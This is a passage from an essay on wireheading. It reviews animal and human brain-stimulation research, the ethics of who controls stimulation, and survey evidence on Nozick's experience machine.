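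The one-hour mealtime mattered at least as much as the current. In 1967 Routtenberg and a colleague gave rats without electrodes one hour a day to eat and housed them in running wheels. The rats ran more as they grew thinner, and within 14 days the experimenters had to remove all ten to save them. Few people would conclude from this that running in a wheel is an overwhelming pleasure. A rat with one short meal a day is already close to starving, and anything that distracts it during that meal or makes it burn more energy can be fatal.

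Rats with unlimited access to drugs can die from them even when their food isn't restricted. Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise (1985) let rats inject themselves with heroin or cocaine through a tube in a vein at any hour for 30 days. The heroin rats slowly increased their intake over the first two weeks, but they kept their weight, groomed themselves and looked healthy. The cocaine rats alternated between binges and periods of taking none. They stopped grooming, and some lost nearly half their weight. By the end, 36 per cent of the heroin rats and 90 per cent of the cocaine rats had died.

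Pearce's remark that animals with unlimited cocaine die within a month is thus close to the truth. But most of the heroin rats took the drug every day without neglecting themselves, so some artificial rewards seem to disrupt an animal's life more than others. Stimulants like cocaine keep an animal awake and suppress its appetite, and some of the damage may come from these effects rather than from craving.

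### What animals choose when they have alternatives

In most of these experiments, the animal had little else to do. When experimenters offer another reward, many animals choose it instead. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir and colleagues (2007) let 43 rats choose eight times a day between two levers, one for an injection of cocaine and the other for 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day the rats first tried each lever twice, so they knew what they were choosing. According to the review *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models*, 94 per cent of the animals preferred the sweet water and continued to do so over 15 days.

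Company can be an even stronger rival. *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* describes the usual method, in which two rats live together and one then learns to press a lever to meet the other. *What does a dollar mean to you?* summarises a study of this kind, in which every rat chose company over cocaine every time unless the experimenters delayed the meeting considerably or punished the rat for choosing it. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, from 2026, extends the work to rats that had stopped taking cocaine or heroin. The researchers also found that rats would work to stimulate the same cells that meeting young rats had activated. Company and stimulation therefore seem to use some of the same brain circuitry, and a lonely animal may be easier to addict partly because it has few other ways to activate that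 circuitry.

These results might not extend to every drug, because cocaine may be less rewarding than people assume. *Extended heroin access increases heroin choices over a potent nondrug alternative* (2013) reports that more rats choose heroin over sweet water after long daily access to heroin, while the share that prefer cocaine stays fairly low. We can therefore learn little about rats that already have a habit by studying rats with no history of heavy use.

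Results with electrical stimulation vary. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making than Food*, hungry rats chose between sugar pellets and current. They either preferred the sugar or showed no clear preference, and raising the frequency of the current did not reliably change their choices.

In the 2026 experiment, Pascoli and colleagues offered 68 mice that were not hungry a choice between a drop of fat and two short bursts of light. Twenty-seven preferred the fat, 28 had no clear preference and 13 preferred the light. The researchers then increased the stimulation to 30 bursts for 27 of the 68 mice. Of these, 14 switched to the light, seven had preferred it all along and six stayed with the fat.

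Most of the mice abandoned the fat when the artificial reward became strong enough. This suggests that good food may limit people's use of stimulation when it is weak, but not when it gives far more pleasure than ordinary life can, as Ng wants. Good company may not limit it either, but we can't tell whether the mice would also have given up contact with other mice.

### Mice that accept punishment

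A strong preference is not necessarily an addiction, since someone may prefer wine to water and still give up wine when it begins to ruin their health. To find out whether mice could stop, Pascoli and colleagues first let them press a lever to earn up to 80 light stimulations a day for 12 days. All the mice learned to press it eagerly. In a separate test, mice that had gone 30 days without stimulation pressed the lever repeatedly, although it now produced only the flashing lamp that used to accompany the stimulation.

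The researchers then gave each mouse a half-second shock to the feet with every third stimulation. They chose a shock just strong enough to make mice stop pressing for sugar altogether. All but one of the mice either cut their stimulation by more than 80 per cent or cut it by less than 20 per cent and went on accepting the shocks. When the researchers repeated the test with cocaine, five of 22 mice persisted, which is close to the one in five that other experimenters have found in rodents.

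The persistent mice pulled their tails out of hot water as quickly as the others, so they felt pain normally. They also hadn't worked harder for stimulation beforehand, when each successive reward required more presses. The clearest early difference was impatience. Each stimulation came five seconds after the mouse had earned it, and by the end of training, the mice that would later persist made more useless presses during the wait. They also had a more active orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps weigh rewards. When the researchers suppressed activity there, the mice became less compulsive.

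*Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (2018) reports the same division among genetically identical mice, only a fraction of which persisted. Christian Lüscher, who led the work in Geneva, said in Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018) that his group did not yet know why the mice differed, though their life experiences might have changed how their genes worked. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (2026) reports the same division in mice that poked their noses into a hole instead of pressing a lever.

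These experiments stimulated dopamine cells directly, so they are good evidence about "wanting" but poor evidence about electrodes that excite other fibres. If people varied as the mice did, many users of a stimulator could stop when it began to harm them, but a minority could not, and doctors would have no reliable way to identify them in advance. Ng offered to test the machine on himself, but that would show only whether he was in the minority.

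### A woman who could not stop

The fullest human case is a 48-year-old woman whom Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues examined in New York and described in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (1986). *The Erotic Button* gives her history. A slipped disc had left her with severe pain in her back and legs, which surgery, drugs and acupuncture had failed to cure. She took methadone for the pain and had once abused alcohol. In about 1979 doctors put an electrode into her thalamus, a region deep in the brain that relays touch and pain signals. It relieved her pain for six months and then stopped working.

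Four years later, doctors placed a second electrode in another part of her thalamus, on the right side. It also relieved the pain for a few months. She soon discovered that turning up its dial produced erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* reproduces a passage in which the doctors report that she liked to keep the current at 75 per cent of its maximum and add short bursts at full strength. The bursts aroused her but never produced an orgasm.

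At her worst she stimulated herself all day. She stopped washing, neglected her family and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to increase the current, although strong stimulation sometimes made her heart race. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, and each time she soon demanded it back. In the two years before the report, she had frequent attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself, drank water compulsively and did almost nothing else.

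When Portenoy and colleagues tested her with the current on, the left side of her body became weak and numb. Her verbal skills declined while her spatial skills improved, and the stress hormone cortisol rose in her blood. Her brain used more glucose in both hemispheres. According to *The Erotic Button*, her IQ had fallen from 99 to 88 in three years and her memory score from about 96 to 64. Chronic pain, methadone and isolation could also have contributed to these declines. Nobody has published what became of her.

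She called the experience a "pleasant discomfort". Berridge told the essay's writer that nobody would volunteer for such an electrode based on her description, and that there is a huge gap between how the current felt and how badly she wanted it. She probably felt some pleasure, though much less than her behaviour would suggest. Her doctors described the response as pleasurable. The essay's writer goes further than Berridge and concludes that she cannot have felt any pleasure, but harm to her body does not rule it out.

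Her case is also evidence against the claim that stimulation never fades. Its effect on her pain twice wore off within months. She tampered with the device to get a stronger current, perhaps because the erotic feeling was weakening too, or perhaps because her craving was growing. Her anxiety may have been a form of withdrawal, but it could equally have come from the current itself or from two years of doing almost nothing.

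### How rare are such cases?

*Self-stimulatory behavior associated with deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Morgan, diDonato and colleagues, 2006), a short letter to a medical journal, describes compulsive use of electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus. Stimulation there can produce a "morphine-like" euphoria, and patients may then operate the device to get it again. Mind Hacks describes what is probably the same work, in which a man with Parkinson's disease discovered that switching his stimulator off and on gave him this sensation and became fond of it.

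If the patient had to switch the device off and on to feel euphoric, constant current was presumably no longer enough. His brain may have adapted to it within hours or days and responded only when the current changed. One patient's habit is weak evidence, but it suggests that a stimulator could lose its effect in normal use and regain it after a pause, as the opponent-process theory predicts.

Most patients with Parkinson's disease have no such trouble. *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Scherrer, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 years of research and found that in most studies fewer patients had impulsive or compulsive disorders after surgery than before. The decrease may be due to changes in medication rather than the current, because patients usually take less dopamine medication after the operation, and that medication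 can cause these disorders. Comparisons of the same patients with the current on and off gave more mixed results.

According to the report that Ng cites, some patients who controlled their own current used it moderately, so a person with the button can still stop. But patients can stop more easily if they find the current only mildly pleasant, or get impatient with it as Heath's patient with narcolepsy often did, than if they find it overwhelming.

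Surgeons have implanted electrodes in the brains of more than 100,000 people, and doctors have published only a handful of cases of compulsive self-stimulation. Even if many more went unreported, the proportion would be tiny. But this low rate is a poor guide to what would happen with Ng's machine, because surgeons usually aim at circuits for movement and try to avoid causing pleasure, and most patients can adjust the current only within narrow limits set by a doctor. Portenoy's patient could turn her current up to full strength, and her electrode happened to arouse her. Ng would give everyone a device much more like hers.

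## Who should control the stimulation?

Portenoy's patient could turn up the current herself, and her family could not keep the dial from her for long. Most patients need a doctor to change their settings, so a doctor may have to decide how happy a patient should be.

### A request to be a little happier

A 33-year-old German man had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, which had helped with his long-standing obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety. When their battery needed replacing, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages at a hospital in Tübingen and asked him to rate how he felt at each on a scale of 1 to 10. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, gives his answers.

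| Volts | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | About normal | About normal |
| 4 | 10 | None |
| 5 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the patient smiled broadly and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts the ecstasy felt almost out of control. He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, which would also make the $5,000 battery last longer.

These ratings are better evidence than Heath's description of B-19 that an electrode can cause intense pleasure, because the patient gave them himself, one setting at a time. Relief from anxiety cannot be the whole explanation, since 5 volts still felt fantastic when his anxiety had nearly returned to its starting level. But the ratings come from a single session, so we can't tell from them whether the pleasure would have lasted.

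The next day, before going home, the man asked for a higher voltage. He felt fine, but thought he needed to be "a little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that moods should be able to rise and fall so that good events can still feel good.

Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed the case in a 2012 article, "How Happy Is Too Happy?". They argued that doctors need not go beyond what a treatment requires just because a patient wants it, and that heart patients do not decide how to calibrate their pacemakers. They did not think raising someone's happiness with electrodes was wrong in itself, but they objected that nobody had shown it to be beneficial, that it could do serious harm, and that it was expensive. The equipment cost about $20,000, and the operation and hospital care another $50,000 to $100,000.

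The cost is a good reason not to operate on healthy people, but this man already had his electrodes, and a higher voltage would only have drained the battery sooner. The pacemaker comparison is also weak, because a cardiologist can measure a heartbeat, while Synofzik had to ask his patient how he felt. Synofzik's point about moods is a strong objection to 4 volts, where the man already rated his happiness at 10 and good news could not have raised the rating, but the man had asked for only a little more happiness.

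A better reason for caution is that one extra volt took his anxiety from nothing to 7, so someone adjusting a device by feel could easily overshoot. He might also become hypomanic, a state of elation and overactivity that can feel excellent but lead to reckless decisions. These dangers justify an upper limit and regular check-ups, but they do not rule out a small increase for a few weeks. The man soon stopped coming to his check-ups, and Frank wonders whether he found a more willing doctor. If he did, the refusal meant that he got the higher voltage without Synofzik's supervision.

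Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered brain stimulation for depression, would also have refused. She told Frank that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that the rest is their own responsibility. But it isn't obvious that treatment should stop at zero. The widow who consulted Friedman had been well above zero all her life, and nobody thought she should be brought down to normal.

Mayberg also predicts that patients whose reward system is stimulated will demand more and more current. Schlaepfer, who stimulates the medial forebrain bundle, replies that he has never seen hypomania in these patients, and that too much current at worst makes them tingle as if they had drunk too much coffee. This is some evidence against her prediction, but his patients had little chance to increase the current themselves because a doctor controlled the settings.

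The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys described a harder case to a Dutch newspaper. After an operation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, a young woman still had her compulsions but suddenly felt very happy and asked him to leave the device's settings alone. He told her that his job was to rid her of her complaints, and switched it off. He could reasonably keep looking for a setting that relieved her compulsions. But if there was none, switching the device off would take away her happiness without treating her illness, and it is hard to see how that would be good for her.

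### When does approval count?

Denys's patient approved of the current while it was running, so the current may have caused her approval. According to Discover's *The Man Who Fought a Bull With Mind Control*, when José Delgado's electrodes made people move, some insisted that they had meant to. People might likewise mistake a preference caused by stimulation for their own. But someone who refuses stimulation without having felt it may be refusing out of ignorance.

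One solution is to rely on the consent people give beforehand. This protects them from forced stimulation, but they cannot know in advance what it will be like. In *Nothing to Lose, Absolutely Everything to Gain*, Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2021) interviewed six Australians with severe depression before they received electrodes, and five of them again some months later. A mental health tribunal had approved every operation. The patients knew more about the risks of surgery than about those of stimulation. After one adjustment to the stimulation, a patient could not stop talking and found the experience "very frightening". Thomson and colleagues recommend asking for consent repeatedly as such effects appear. This is sensible, but by then the stimulation has already affected the brains of the people being asked.

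Doctors can instead switch the current off and ask the patient during the pause. This works only if the pause outlasts any withdrawal. Suppose a woman's brain has adapted to the stimulation, so that her mood drops by 6 units when the current stops, and this effect halves every day. The effect takes four days to fall below half a unit. If the doctors ask her on the first day, she will compare the stimulation with a misery that it caused. A pause can also bring back the illness, and a severely depressed person may not judge well either.

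Pausing the stimulation worked better for a Dutch man with Parkinson's disease, whose doctors described his case in 2004. Stimulation let him move but made him manic, and without it he was severely disabled. With the current reduced, he was calm and his doctors judged him competent to decide. He chose to have the stimulation back and live in a psychiatric ward. His choice is credible because he had experienced both conditions and was not manic when he made it.

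A third possible test is whether people can stop. It depends on what they do, so a stimulated person cannot pass just by saying that all is well. Portenoy's patient would have failed. But someone whose depression returns without the current may be unable to stop for the same reason that a diabetic cannot stop taking insulin. And a person who could stop might still be wasting years on a pleasure they would once have despised.

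Some philosophers, including David DeGrazia, would give the stimulated person's view more weight. They hold that a change in personality is authentic if the person identifies with it afterwards and understands how it came about. On this view, people are not bound for ever by the values they used to have. But if a device directly caused people to approve of it, they could meet this condition however badly their lives were going, because they could know exactly how it worked and still approve.

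The three tests have different weaknesses, so they are more convincing together. If a woman wanted stimulation beforehand, still wants it after a long enough pause, and can go without it when she has reason to, her approval probably doesn't come from the current alone. The man in Tübingen does fairly well by this standard. He had felt 4 volts the day before, and he made his request at 3 volts, when his mood was about normal. Even so, the session at 4 volts may have left him with a craving, and nobody asked him during a pause.

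Hedonists would use these tests differently, because they think approval matters only as evidence of how someone feels. If the pleasure were real and lasting, they could favour continuing the current even for someone who failed all three tests.

Problems of this kind may be uncommon in ordinary treatment. UCSF Decision Lab's *Personality changes in deep brain stimulation* (2018) discusses a review by Frederic Gilbert and colleagues, who looked at more than 1,500 papers and found little robust evidence that stimulation changes personality. The group also warned against generalising across studies of such different uses, so the finding may not apply to a device designed to cause great pleasure.

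A woman with an implant may see her feelings differently even if her personality stays the same. In *Losing Meaning*, Leuenberger (2021) argues that people who can trace a feeling to an implant may stop treating it as a response to their lives. If the woman's delight in her daughter's visits rises and falls with the voltage, she may start to wonder whether it has anything to do with her daughter. Leuenberger thinks this is more likely when the change is sudden and its cause is obvious, which is a reason to adjust settings slowly and to be wary of letting people control the settings themselves.

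### How much control patients want

Many patients do not want to adjust their own stimulation. In *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021) followed 52 people with Parkinson's disease from before their operations until six months afterwards. The patients came to want less control of their settings over time, although the researchers had expected them to want more. The table gives the percentage of the 39 patients with complete interviews who expressed each wish. Many expressed more than one, so the columns add up to more than 100.

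| Wish | Before surgery | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be in charge of the settings | 49 | 51 | 31 |
| To share control with the medical team | 46 | 33 | 49 |
| To leave the settings to the team | 54 | 59 | 77 |

Patients who wanted to control the device themselves said they wanted to control their own bodies, cope with varying symptoms, and avoid long journeys to the clinic. Those who did not said they trusted the team or feared harming themselves. Over the same period, the patients came to feel more in control of their lives. The more this feeling grew, the less control of the device they tended to want, though the link was weak. It seems that people can give up control of a device and gain control of what they care about, such as being able to go out.

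Merner and colleagues also describe a study of 15 people with electrodes for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder, most of whom would not have been comfortable with sole or primary control of the stimulation. But nearly all these patients were using stimulation to treat an illness, and patients have little reason to adjust a steady setting that works. People who bought a stimulator for pleasure might feel very differently.

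### Control by other people

A patient who presses the button does not always control the stimulation. B-19 pressed his own button, but Robert Heath decided when he could have it and what the stimulation was for. One purpose was to change B-19's sexual orientation. The American Psychiatric Association then classified homosexuality as a "sexual deviation", according to The Tulane Hullabaloo's *Tulane Medical School's controversial history of gay conversion therapy*. Moan and Heath used the pleasure and sexual motivation from the stimulation to get him to begin sexual behaviour with women.

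Accounts differ on how B-19 came to consent, but Scientific American reports that he was in police custody when he agreed, and a man in custody may feel that he can't refuse. According to Genetic Literacy Project, Heath later said that B-19 had remained heterosexual and had a ten-month affair with a married woman. Even if the affair took place, it does not show that his desires had changed.

Other doctors did little to restrain Heath. *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (2000), a case study in medical ethics, describes about 100 patients over three decades, beginning in 1950. For almost twenty years, the profession and the press nearly always praised the work, and sharp public criticism began only in the early 1970s. The Independent's *The man who fried gay people’s brains* reports that Heath also tested a "brainwashing" drug on a prisoner for the CIA, and that the army hired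 his department after he gave a talk on brain stimulation. Both projects used drugs, so they show government interest in controlling minds, but not that anyone used electrodes to do it.

Delgado, who worked at Yale, hoped brain stimulation would make people freer. Delgado (1969), in *Physical Control of the Mind*, describes a "stimoceiver", a small radio device that could stimulate three places in the brain and record from three while its wearer moved about. He became famous in 1965 for stopping a charging bull by stimulating its brain by radio. According to Horgan, in *Tribute to Jose Delgado, Legendary and Slightly Scary Pioneer of Mind Control*, the New York Times Magazine called him the prophet of a "psychocivilized society" whose members would alter their own mental functions. Delgado described himself as a libertarian and a pacifist, and wanted to free people from mental illness and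 violent aggression.

Under his plan, the people whose aggression most worries others may be the least willing to have it removed, and someone would then have to decide whether to remove it against their will. Delgado assured his critics that stimulation could not implant particular thoughts, direct anger at a chosen target or make people carry out complex tasks. But a controller does not need such precision. Olds steered his first rat with current alone, and anyone who can give or withhold a strong reward might train a person in a similar way.

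Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*, propose that brain stimulation counts as mind control when it changes a person's behaviour, the person has not consented to that change, and whoever controls the current intends the change. They apply these conditions to a man with epilepsy whom Delgado and his colleagues stimulated in the caudate nucleus, deep in the brain. The man was normally reserved, but the current made him joke and sing loudly. The effect was accidental the first time, but the researchers then repeated the stimulation knowing what to expect, and there is no record that he had agreed. Koivuniemi and Otto therefore count the repetition as mind control, even though nobody meant him harm.

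By the same reasoning, doctors should ask for fresh consent when a treatment has an unexpected benefit. One man's electrodes did not relieve his anxiety but greatly reduced his drinking. If his doctors kept the current on for that reason, they would need his agreement to treat the drinking. These conditions help identify abuse, but they do not settle whether B-19's consent in custody was free, or what to do when the current has influenced the patient's answer.

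### Could widespread use damage a society?

In *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) worry about what would happen if nobody controlled stimulation. They expect technology to make artificial pleasures stronger, cheaper and easier to get. Some users would neglect their work, their health and their children. If this spread faster than laws and customs could adapt, deaths would rise, births would fall, and society might become too weak to survive other disasters. They think stimulation alone is very unlikely to cause human extinction.

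They also set out what would make an artificial pleasure dangerous to a whole society. People would be able to make it from freely available instructions, and they would be tempted to keep increasing the dose and to share it with others. Its harm would become obvious only after many people were using it. Today's electrodes hardly fit this description, because they require brain surgery, which carries about a 3 per cent risk of bleeding and a 3 to 5 per cent risk of an infection that means another operation.

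Most of the evidence comes from drugs. Alcohol greatly increased deaths in Russia in the late twentieth century, and opioid overdoses killed about 49,000 Americans in 2017. These cases show that a pleasure can do enormous harm when it is cheap and easy to get. But opioids kill largely by stopping breathing, and Turchin and Denkenberger accept that pure stimulation probably would not do this. They also point out that most people never try hard drugs, even though they could get them.

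Turchin and Denkenberger's evidence about stimulation itself is much weaker. They cite Olds and Milner for rats that pressed a lever for cocaine until they died. But Olds and Milner gave their rats electrical current, not cocaine, and Turchin and Denkenberger say elsewhere in the paper that the experiment did not measure starvation. They also assume, as Ng does, that electrical stimulation does not cause tolerance.

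The size of the danger depends on how many people use stimulation and how many users cannot stop. Nobody knows either proportion, because the stimulator does not yet exist. Suppose a country has 100 million adults, one in ten buys a stimulator, and one in twenty buyers becomes unable to control it. That would ruin the lives of 500,000 people, which would be a public health disaster but affect only 0.5 per cent of adults. Incapacitating a tenth of adults would require half of them to buy a stimulator and a fifth of the buyers to lose control.

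This calculation leaves out people who keep their jobs but spend every evening alone with the machine. A slight loss of interest in other people across half the population could affect birth rates and friendships more than a small number of ruined lives would. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore describe a possible danger worth watching for but do not show that it is likely.

### Stimulation without surgery

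Reward stimulation currently requires surgery, so people can have it only if a surgeon agrees to operate and a hospital allows it. Simple electrical devices for home use need no surgeon, and some are little more than a 9-volt battery and two wires on the scalp. But they do not cause euphoria, and their current is too diffuse to target the reward areas deep in the brain.

Focused ultrasound can reach those areas, so it is more likely to make surgery unnecessary. In small trials, researchers have aimed low-intensity ultrasound at the nucleus accumbens of people addicted to drugs to try to reduce their cravings. American regulators have approved a far stronger beam that destroys a little brain tissue to stop a tremor, but that approval does not cover gentle stimulation of reward areas. Before ultrasound could be used for pleasure rather than to treat craving, doctors would still have to find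 a target and a pattern of pulses that reliably produced pleasure, and a home device would have to aim at that target without a specialist.

If researchers solved those problems, such a device could be hard to regulate. Changing the settings on a medical device might be enough to turn it into a source of pleasure, and people could share those settings online. Turchin and Denkenberger mention compulsory breaks and a legal limit on the strength of stimulation, but warn that strict rules could push people towards a black market. A manufacturer that charged by the hour would also have a reason to make its device hard to stop using.

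A simple safeguard would be to let users turn the stimulation down immediately but make them wait a week for any increase. They would still control their devices, but they would get more stimulation only if they kept wanting it all week. The man in Tübingen, who was thinking of the weeks ahead, could have waited that long, but Portenoy's patient might have looked for a way around the delay.

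## What do reactions to pleasure machines show?

Nozick assumed that most people would refuse a lifetime in his experience machine, and for decades philosophers cited this refusal as if it settled the case against hedonism. According to Lorenzo Buscicchi's *The Experience Machine*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one researcher listed 28 scholars who had called the argument a successful refutation. Around 2010 philosophers began to survey people about the machine. Most people do refuse it, but changing a few details of the story can reduce the refusers to a minority.

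### How many people refuse

In August 2012 Dan Weijers, a philosopher in New Zealand, gave questionnaires to first-year philosophy and marketing students. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original experience machine scenario, 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality (Weijers 2014, *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*). When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) used a shorter version, 71 per cent refused to enter the machine. Professional philosophers refuse about as often. In a 2020 PhilPapers poll of 1,642 philosophers, 77 per cent said they would not enter, 13 per cent said they would, and the rest gave some other answer (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*).

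A later survey found much less reluctance. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked 140 American adults to imagine being offered a permanent place in an experience machine after having already tried one. In the scenario, life in the machine had been far more enjoyable than ordinary life, although it still seemed to include hard decisions and grief. When asked what would be best for themselves, 42 per cent accepted the offer.

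Weijers regards this as Nozick's offer with the distractions removed, but he also asked different people, so the wording may not explain the whole change. Those who accepted tended to be more interested in virtual reality and to have felt depressed more often in the past week. He tested many traits without correcting for chance findings, so these links are only suggestive.

### People who are already in the machine

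In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed reversing Nozick's question by asking whether people already in a machine would leave it. They should want to leave if they value reality, but stay if they simply prefer the life they know.

Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy whether they would leave a simulated life. In the story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, apologises for a mistake and tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program. He then asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard gave each of three versions to 24 students. When the story included nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent chose reality. When real life meant a maximum security prison, 13 per cent did, and when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 per cent did.

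He concluded that people are attached to the life they have, whether real or virtual. This is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds that people may also refuse Nozick's machine because they dislike risk. He also notes that some users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning there.

The figure of 13 per cent is not directly comparable with the 84 per cent who reject Nozick's machine, though the two are often presented as if they were. Someone can value reality a great deal and still not want to spend a lifetime in a cell for it. Buscicchi's article gives both figures without mentioning the prison. The students who knew nothing about their real lives give a fairer comparison, and slightly more than half of them chose to leave the only life they remembered.

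A rough calculation shows how much of the refusal familiarity might explain. Suppose a share *b* of people would choose reality if neither life were familiar, and familiarity moves a share *s* towards whichever life they already have. Then

*b* + *s* = 84 per cent for people outside the machine, and

*b* − *s* = 54 per cent for people inside it.

This gives *b* = 69 and *s* = 15, so about two thirds would still choose reality. This estimate is rough because the two groups of students read different stories, and with 24 people in a group, the 54 per cent could easily be 20 points too high or too low.

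In 2011 the philosopher Basil Smith raised a different problem, that people who leave De Brigard's machine lose everyone they know. When Smith stressed that leaving would mean starting life again, 71 per cent of respondents chose to stay, compared with 59 per cent in a similar version of De Brigard's scenario. Smith's sample came from two countries and included people who were not students. Wanting to keep one's friends is hardly an irrational preference for the familiar. It does not clearly support the value of reality either, because those friends might be simulations.

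### A decision for Boris

Weijers tried to remove any preference for the familiar. In his story, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and will not remember choosing. When asked what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring everyone else, about 55 per cent of the students said the machine.

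That is about 40 points higher than for Nozick's original story. Weijers used intermediate versions to find the source of the difference. Clearing up the wording added about 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and making the machine as familiar as reality added another 12. An earlier run in 2011 also found a 12-point difference for familiarity, from 48 to 60 per cent.

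*Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, an earlier paper by Weijers, argued that status quo bias best explains why people refuse pleasure machines. His own experiments suggest that it is only one of several causes, and not the largest. The effect of choosing for a stranger is hard to interpret. Weijers thinks distance makes us more rational, but we may know too little about what a stranger cares about and fall back on pleasure because nearly everyone wants it.

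Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that people could send Boris to the machine and still think reality is good for him, because they may think that so much extra pleasure is worth more. To test this, Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way and presented it to 81 people online. Seventy-three, or 90 per cent, chose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

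| Scenario | Which life is more pleasant | Chose reality, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard's prison | The machine | 13 |
| Boris, in Weijers | The machine | 45 |
| De Brigard's Monaco | Probably reality | 50 |
| Nozick's machine, in Weijers | The machine | 84 |
| Boris, in Rowland | Neither | 90 |

Most of the table fits Rowland's suggestion that people value both pleasure and reality and will trade some of one for enough of the other. The Monaco result, where half the students stayed in the machine, does not fit. A rich artist's life is real and sounds delightful, so if students cared only about pleasure and reality, nearly all of them should have left the machine for it. This is better evidence for De Brigard's theory than the prison result, though some students may have doubted that they would enjoy being rich in Monaco.

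Rowland's own result has a weakness that critics call the freebie problem. Suppose a man thinks there is only one chance in ten that reality makes a life better, and that if it does, it is worth 20 units of happiness. He should choose reality whenever

(chance that reality matters) × (its value if it does) > extra pleasure in the machine.

For him the left side is 2. He would enter Nozick's machine for any gain above 2 units, and is nearly a hedonist. But Rowland lets him have reality without giving anything up, so he chooses it, and the survey groups him with people who would give up a great deal for it.

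Buscicchi also objects that people could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a convinced hedonist would say. But Rowland had asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Most described reality as mattering in itself. Their explanations are better evidence than the 90 per cent figure alone, because people who chose reality only because they lost nothing by it would have had no reason to say that it mattered in itself.

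### Distrust of the device

People may refuse the machine because they doubt it would work as described. Weijers judged that 34 per cent of the students who refused had rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down or fail to deliver its bliss. Another 10 per cent had added something to the story, including students who called the machine scary or unnatural. Buscicchi reasonably objects to this classification, because Nozick himself complained that the machine's world was artificial.

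Leaving out everyone in both groups would remove about 29 of the 66 refusals, and the remaining 37 would still be nearly three times the 13 students who accepted. This adjustment is slightly unfair, since some of those who accepted may have misread the story too. People also cannot always tell why they made a choice. Still, distrust does not seem to explain most of the refusals among Weijers's students.

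When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent. Part of the rise may be because people trust a pill more than a less familiar tank with electrodes. But the pill also leaves people in the real world, changing how they feel without giving them false beliefs about what they are doing, much as cocaine can.

For this reason, the pill is weak evidence about Nozick's machine and better evidence about wireheading. Someone who took it could keep their job and friends, like Smart's man who goes home to his switch. The result suggests that about half of us might accept such a pill if we thought it safe.

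Far fewer people accept pleasure when it replaces everything else. Kimberly Inglis (2021) asked participants at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives a constant high like that of heroin, with no virtual world. This future is close to the hedonium that some utilitarians recommend. Only 5.3 per cent of participants said it was a good future that we should want to achieve.

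Unlike the others, her question concerns everyone instead of one person, and asks about a future to aim for instead of a choice to make. Buscicchi suggests that people may apply moral standards to a plan for the whole world that they would not apply to their own lives. Some may also have pictured boredom or squalor, although the story describes uninterrupted bliss. So the result shows that people strongly dislike universal wireheading, but not that they think each wirehead's life would go badly.

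### Concern for other people

Some participants refuse the machine for the sake of their families, even when told not to consider them. One of Weijers's students wrote of having responsibilities to others. In Guido Löhr's study (2019), philosophers who chose reality said that they could not ignore a husband and son, or that a girlfriend would be sad.

Weijers tested the importance of relationships in his 2018 survey. A second group of 101 people read the same story as the first group, with the added detail that all their friends and relations had already entered machines of their own and nobody would see them again in reality. In this group 68 per cent accepted the machine, compared with 42 per cent in the first.

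Other people therefore matter a great deal to these decisions. But those who refused may still have been answering the right question, because losing your friends might make your own life worse, whatever it does to them. An objective list theorist would predict the rise, because someone who stays out of the machine no longer has these real friendships to protect. A hedonist would predict it too, because a world without friends or family would be lonely.

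Weijers concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, because the share of people who stayed out of the machine fell from 58 to 32 per cent. But these percentages show how many people preferred reality, not how strongly they preferred it. If many in the first group only slightly preferred reality, making it slightly less appealing could have changed their answers.

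### An evolved or learned attachment to reality

According to Crisp, we admire achievement because it once brought food and status. According to Silverstein, we dislike illusion because it usually leads to misery. Either account could explain why people refuse the machine even when they trust the technology and have no dependants, but these surveys test neither. Researchers might test whether people with long experience of harmless illusions care less about reality, though the results would be better evidence about learning than about evolution.

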